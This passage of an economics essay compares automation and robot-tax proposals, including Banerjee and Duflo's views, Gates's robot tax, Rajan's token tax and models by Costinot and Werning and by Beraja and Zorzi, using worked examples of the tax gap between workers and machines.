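Banerjee's claim that money can't fully replace a job is based on an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra, published in 2022 as *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. The experiment involved 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had little chance of paid work. One group received a job for two months, a second received about the same money without working, and a third served as a comparison. The job improved mental well-being, mainly among men, but the money alone did not. Two-thirds of the people with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

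The result is striking because the refugees were very poor and could have used the cash. It supports Banerjee's main point that wages do not capture all the value of work. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the labour market friction reflects only lost earnings. Including the other value of work would increase that friction and raise the optimal automation tax.

The experiment doesn't show how much this loss would add in the United States, because the refugees had long been idle in a camp and were given work rather than losing it. An American who loses a $50,000 job may miss the routine and the company just as much, or may have a family, a church and a garden that make up for them. The experiment also compared having work with having none. If a displaced clerk finds a worse-paid job within a month, most of this loss ends when the new job starts, and only the lower pay remains.

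### AI software and the payroll tax

None of the tax studies covers the adoption of modern AI. In South Korea, the smaller credit had no measurable effect on investment in intangible assets, which include software, even though some business programs were eligible. The credit was mainly for factory equipment, so this is a weak test. The closest parallel is probably the computers that Tuzel and Zhang studied, because those computers also took over routine office work. But firms usually rent AI services, so the tax gap they face comes mostly from the payroll tax.

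These tax studies all measure the effects of making machines cheaper or more expensive. None examines a change in a tax on wages, even though that is the first rule on Banerjee and Duflo's list. Some indirect evidence comes from South Korea, where workplaces more severely affected by a minimum wage increase were more likely to automate afterwards, especially in manufacturing. A payroll tax also makes workers more expensive, so it may well have the same effect, though employers can recover part of the tax by paying lower wages, which a minimum wage prevents.

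Early findings on AI and jobs are mixed. According to the OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market*, older kinds of AI were associated with slower growth in full-time permanent jobs in South Korea between 2018 and 2023, especially in manufacturing, but generative AI was not. In a survey, 95.5 percent of Korean firms reported no change in team size after adopting AI. Park and Shin found that AI raised both employment and output per worker but lowered labour's share of income. A technology that raises output per worker is not so-so automation, so if Park and Shin's result holds for newer systems, the tax argument would apply less well to AI than to the robots it was written about. However, most of this evidence is about AI that could do far less office work than current systems can.

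## Remedies compared: rebalanced taxes, robot taxes and their critics

Banerjee and Duflo blame the tax code for some automation, but in their book they discuss a robot tax without recommending one. They doubt it would be practical, because most robots are built into larger machines that still need operators, though fewer than before, and a tax office would have to decide which part of the machine is the robot. Firms would then look for ways around the definition, which could distort their choices further.

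Limits on automation would be popular. In a poll cited in *Good Economics for Hard Times*, even the most partisan Americans on both sides agreed that machines should mainly take over "dangerous and dirty" jobs. Banerjee and Duflo also consider laws that make it harder to dismiss workers. Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have argued that firms may hire fewer people if they can't predict what dismissing them will cost. Banerjee and Duflo note that European countries that loosened such laws do not seem to have lower unemployment. That weakens the usual objection, but it doesn't show that the laws would reduce automation, because a firm that expects trouble dismissing people has one more reason to buy a machine instead of hiring.

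### Helping workers, and paying for it

Banerjee and Duflo are more enthusiastic about helping the people who lose their jobs. Speaking to Fitch, they praised Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers displaced by imports. It paid up to $10,000 a year for training and extended unemployment benefits for up to three years. Some caseworkers were more lenient than others, which allowed the economist Ben Hyman to compare similar applicants across 300,000 petitions. Those with lenient caseworkers earned $50,000 more over the next decade. But the regions hit hardest by trade received only 23 cents a head from the programme, against $549 a head in lost income, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. They see no reason why one town should bear all the losses from a change that benefits everyone else, whether the cause is imports or new technology.

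Such programmes cost money, and their views on how to raise it are in tension with their argument about automation, which implies that the United States taxes work too heavily. They told Fitch that even Danish tax rates on the rich would leave American revenue far below Denmark's 46 percent of national income. Most tax revenue in Europe comes from average earners, so they want the American middle class to pay more too. They would start with the very rich and ask others to pay more only after voters have seen what the money buys. If Congress then raised payroll or income tax, the tax gap between workers and machines would widen.

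The two positions are compatible if taxes on capital rise more than taxes on labour. In the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues, the number m rises with the government's need for revenue. Raising m from 0.236 to 0.35 gives a best tax rate of 35 percent on capital and 28.7 percent on labour. Workers would pay more than the current 25.5 percent, but the tax system would no longer favour machines.

### Banerjee on South Korea and China

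Banerjee has been more favourable to robot taxes in interviews than in the book. In 2019 he told the *Hindustan Times*, in an interview reprinted by The Business Standard, that South Korea's tax on robots makes companies "internalise the social cost of unemployment". But the tax credit that South Korea cut did not depend on dismissals, so the reform makes machines more expensive without charging firms for unemployment. A firm that buys a robot for a new production line and dismisses nobody loses the same credit as a firm that dismisses twenty people.

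In June 2026, when Shamani asked whether China was right to make it illegal to replace people with AI, Banerjee answered "Yeah, I think so", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. His reasons support a charge on dismissals better than a ban. A charge equal to the social cost of a dismissal would stop a firm from dismissing someone for a 5 percent gain but not for a 50 percent gain, whereas a ban would stop both.

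Shamani may have been describing a rule narrower than a ban. Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone, with severance pay, when a major change in circumstances makes the employment contract impossible to carry out. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that a company's own decision to switch to AI was not such a change. The company could keep the technology, but the dismissal was unlawful, and an employer normally owes double severance pay for an unlawful dismissal. The rule in effect puts a charge on dismissal, which fits Banerjee's reasoning better than the ban he endorsed.

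American employers already pay a mild charge on dismissals, because states set higher unemployment insurance taxes for firms whose former workers claim more benefits. Such a charge avoids the need to define a robot, but a firm can escape it by not replacing people who leave. It would have raised very little in Germany, where factories adopted robots and hired fewer young people.

### From Gates's robots to Rajan's tokens

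Bill Gates revived the idea of a robot tax in a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz. He pointed out that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and payroll tax, and suggested a similar level of tax on a robot that does the same work. The tax would slow the spread of robots and pay for jobs that need people, such as caring for the elderly and teaching children. The two aims conflict to some extent, since the tax raises no money from robots that firms decide not to buy.

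Gates did not name a rate, but his comparison implies a high one. Payroll tax at 15.3 percent and income tax at about 10 percent come to $12,650 a year on a $50,000 wage. In the worked example, where the worker costs the firm $53,825, if the firm owed the same tax on a machine, the machine would have to cost less than about $41,200 a year before tax to replace the worker. The firm would turn down a $45,000 machine, even though it would use $5,000 less in resources to do the work. Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff revived the robot tax in an October 2025 report on AI and jobs, recommending it for large corporations.

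Acemoglu would rather change existing taxes. In a column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu (2021) calls the favourable treatment of capital income a major fault line in the tax code. He told BloombergQuint that a good first step would be to tax all kinds of capital at around the same rate as labour, because it is hard to design a tax that falls only on the machines that replace people. His automation tax is a fallback if Congress can't agree on that. His co-author Restrepo warned BU Today that their numbers are very uncertain.

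Neither approach was designed for firms that rent AI by the month. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago and a former governor of India's central bank, addresses that case in *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, published in Chicago Booth Review in September 2026. Like Banerjee and Duflo, he starts from the fact that an American firm pays Social Security contributions for a worker but not for AI. He wants governments to find and correct such biases. Because governments are short of money, he suggests they do this partly by taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and AI companies use to bill customers. The rate would start low and rise as governments gain experience, and the tax would have to cover foreign AI providers too.

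Rajan would combine the token tax with a tax credit for firms that train workers. A firm could use one-third of the credit in each year that the worker stays employed, even at another company. A government could also restrict the credit to offsetting the token tax, so that a company that adopts AI and keeps people in work would pay less.

Tokens are much easier to count than robots, but a token count doesn't show how the AI is used. A nurse who uses AI to treat more patients would pay the same tax per token as an insurer that uses it to replace its claims staff. A modest rate would also change few decisions to replace workers. Suppose an AI service could do the $50,000 job for $20,000 a year. A 19 percent tax on the service would match the employer's payroll tax of $3,825, but even a 100 percent tax would leave the AI almost $14,000 cheaper than the worker. When AI is that cheap, a token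 tax mainly raises revenue, and how the government uses that revenue matters more than the tax itself.

### Three models of a robot tax

Diamond and Mirrlees's result implies that a government that can set its other taxes well has no reason to tax machines, so economists who favour a robot tax have to explain what the other taxes cannot do.

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, who summarised their model for VoxEU, want to help routine workers, whose tasks robots can take over. The government can see what people earn but not what kind of work they could do, so it can't simply pay the routine workers. If it taxes high earners heavily to support low earners, some high earners will work less. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and others before any income tax applies, because robots compete with routine workers and make other workers more productive. But it also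 reduces output somewhat, because firms give up robots that were worth having.

In their model, this robot tax is temporary. Older routine workers can no longer change occupation, but young people can still choose what to learn. A permanent tax would raise pay for routine work and draw more young people into jobs that machines do better. The best tax is therefore positive until today's routine workers retire, and zero after that. This argument depends on young people being able to tell which work is safe. Banerjee is pessimistic about accounting, which probably looked like a good choice to many people now in their twenties.

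In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derive formulas for the best tax that rely on evidence about how robots affect people at different levels of pay, rather than on a detailed model of automation. The income tax can already move money from high earners to low earners, so a robot tax is useful only if it narrows the gap at a lower cost. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. South Korea's cut for medium-sized firms, two percent of the machine's price, was within that range. Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising.

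Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi find a reason to slow automation even if the government doesn't aim to reduce inequality. They start from two problems for displaced workers, as described by the Quebec news site Pieuvre: moving to a new job takes time, and workers can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime. Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but raises their income by $12,000 in five years. At 3 percent interest, the later gain is worth about $10,350 today. A worker who could borrow against it would come out slightly ahead, but one who can't may have to sell the car or leave the apartment, as in Banerjee's example. The firm ignores whether workers can borrow when it decides how fast to automate.

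Beraja and Zorzi conclude that automation should proceed at half its present speed, according to Dartmouth, where Zorzi teaches. Zorzi suggested that the tax revenue could pay for retraining or compensation, though the study did not examine this. Slowing automation would be unnecessary if the government could give every displaced worker enough money to get through the transition, but the two find that it still helps when unemployment benefits are generous. Their model is the closest of the three to Banerjee's argument about social cost, and it supports a delay rather than a permanent tax.

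The worked example allows a rough comparison of the policies that have a rate, if each tax applies to the machine's whole yearly cost.

| Policy | The machine replaces the worker if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| Present taxes | $53,825 |
| Robot tax of 1 percent | $53,300 |
| Robot tax of 3.7 percent | $51,900 |
| No employer's payroll tax | $50,000 |
| Acemoglu's automation tax of 10.15 percent | $48,900 |
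| Gates's tax, at the worker's level | $41,200 |

If the worker's time is worth the $50,000 wage, abolishing the employer's payroll tax gives exactly the right result, and a robot tax of 3.7 percent prevents about half of the wasteful cases. The last two policies also block some machines that use fewer resources than the worker, which makes sense only if displaced workers lose enough when they are replaced. Gates's tax would be right if losing the job cost the worker and the state about $8,800 a year for as long as the machine runs. A 55-year-old in a town with no other employer may well lose that much, but a young office worker in a large city probably won't.

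### Summers and the European Parliament

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied to Gates within weeks. Naked Capitalism's *Taxing Robots?* (2017) relates that he objected to singling out robots when many other technologies, such as airport kiosks and word processors, also let firms do more with fewer people. This is a strong objection to Gates's version but a weak one to Acemoglu's first choice, which raises the tax on capital in general, regardless of what a machine does.

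Summers also argued that new machines often improve a product rather than just making it cheaper, as when surgeons operate with robots. A tax that stopped hospitals from buying such robots would be harmful, but a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent would deter few purchases that bring large benefits. Asked about Summers's view that governments can't tell good automation from bad, Restrepo agreed in an interview with BU Today that it is hard, "but hard doesn't mean wrong". That is a fair defence of further research but not yet of an automation tax, because he had no method for telling the two apart.

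More broadly, Summers argued that governments should let the economy grow and then share the gains. He compared a robot tax to a tariff and called it "protectionism against progress". Opening a country to trade is like giving it a new technology, so anyone who opposes tariffs should oppose robot taxes too. The comparison is good, but Costinot and Werning apply the same reasoning to trade and robots and find that a small tax can be justified on both. The United States also did not share the gains from trade, which weakens his case. Banerjee and Duflo cite the 23 cents a head that the losers received from the programme meant for them.

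In a 2016 draft report, the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could tax that contribution. The European Parliament called for laws on robots in February 2017 but rejected the tax. The robot industry welcomed the decision because it thought the tax would hold back innovation. Delvaux's version would have been very hard to administer, because when a robot welds a car body that engineers designed and operators check, no accountant can say how much of the profit comes from the robot.

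Shiller (2017), a Nobel laureate in economics, nevertheless warned against dismissing the idea. He thinks a modest robot tax could help during the transition, as part of a wider plan, and could fund wage insurance for people who have to change careers. His case is partly political, since people may accept protection from a sudden loss more readily than living on money taken from the rich. Banerjee's view that work gives people more than income is consistent with this argument.

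### Productivity, definitions and avoidance

ITIF (2020) rejects the idea of so-so automation, arguing that companies sometimes buy machines that don't pay off, but that any company that did so systematically would lose customers or go out of business. It concludes that "All automation is good automation". This misses the tax argument, which concerns machines that do pay off for the firm. In the worked example, the firm that automates saves $1,825 a year while the economy loses $2,000. Competition would favor that firm over a rival that kept its worker.

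ITIF's concern about productivity is more serious. According to ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), American productivity had grown since 2008 at only half the rate of the previous 13 years, and robots accounted for 10 percent of growth in output per person in rich countries between 1993 and 2016. A heavy robot tax could therefore slow growth considerably. But the 10 percent includes the most useful robots, which firms would buy with or without a small tax. A small tax would prevent only robots that barely pay for themselves, and these add little to growth. A heavier tax like Gates's could also prevent robots that add more.

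ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) adds that many of the jobs machines take over are exhausting or dull, and that governments should help workers adjust instead of suppressing the technology. Banerjee and Duflo would agree that workers should get help. The point about dull jobs has some weight against Banerjee, because people lose less when a machine takes a job they did only for the money. However, the refugees in Bangladesh valued even temporary work enough to do some of it unpaid, so outsiders may misjudge what a job is worth to the person doing it.

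The problem of definition is the hardest to answer. Bruegel (2021), a Brussels think tank, points out that nobody would want to tax a household for buying a washing machine instead of hiring someone to do the laundry. It suggests identifying the sectors where automation changes who gets work, and scaling the tax so that profitable companies pay it. This would spare struggling firms, but it would also make the tax more like a profits tax. A profitable company would pay whether or not its latest machine had replaced anyone, and could try to shift its profits abroad.

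Governments can avoid some of these difficulties by withdrawing a subsidy. South Korea already had a list of equipment that qualified for its credit, so it only had to change the rate. The United States has no separate tax break for robots that it could cut, only bonus depreciation for nearly all equipment. Whatever the method, a company can escape a national tax by moving production to a country without one and importing the goods.

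These problems led Robert Seamans, in Brookings' *Tax not the robots*, to recommend correcting the unequal taxes on capital and labour instead. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose views Naked Capitalism summarises, suggested subsidising low wages, most simply by cutting payroll tax. Employers already report every wage they pay, so a payroll tax cut does not require defining a robot. It also cannot push factories abroad. But Congress would have to replace the lost revenue with higher taxes on capital or with revenue from the middle-class taxes that Banerjee and Duflo already want to spend on other programmes.
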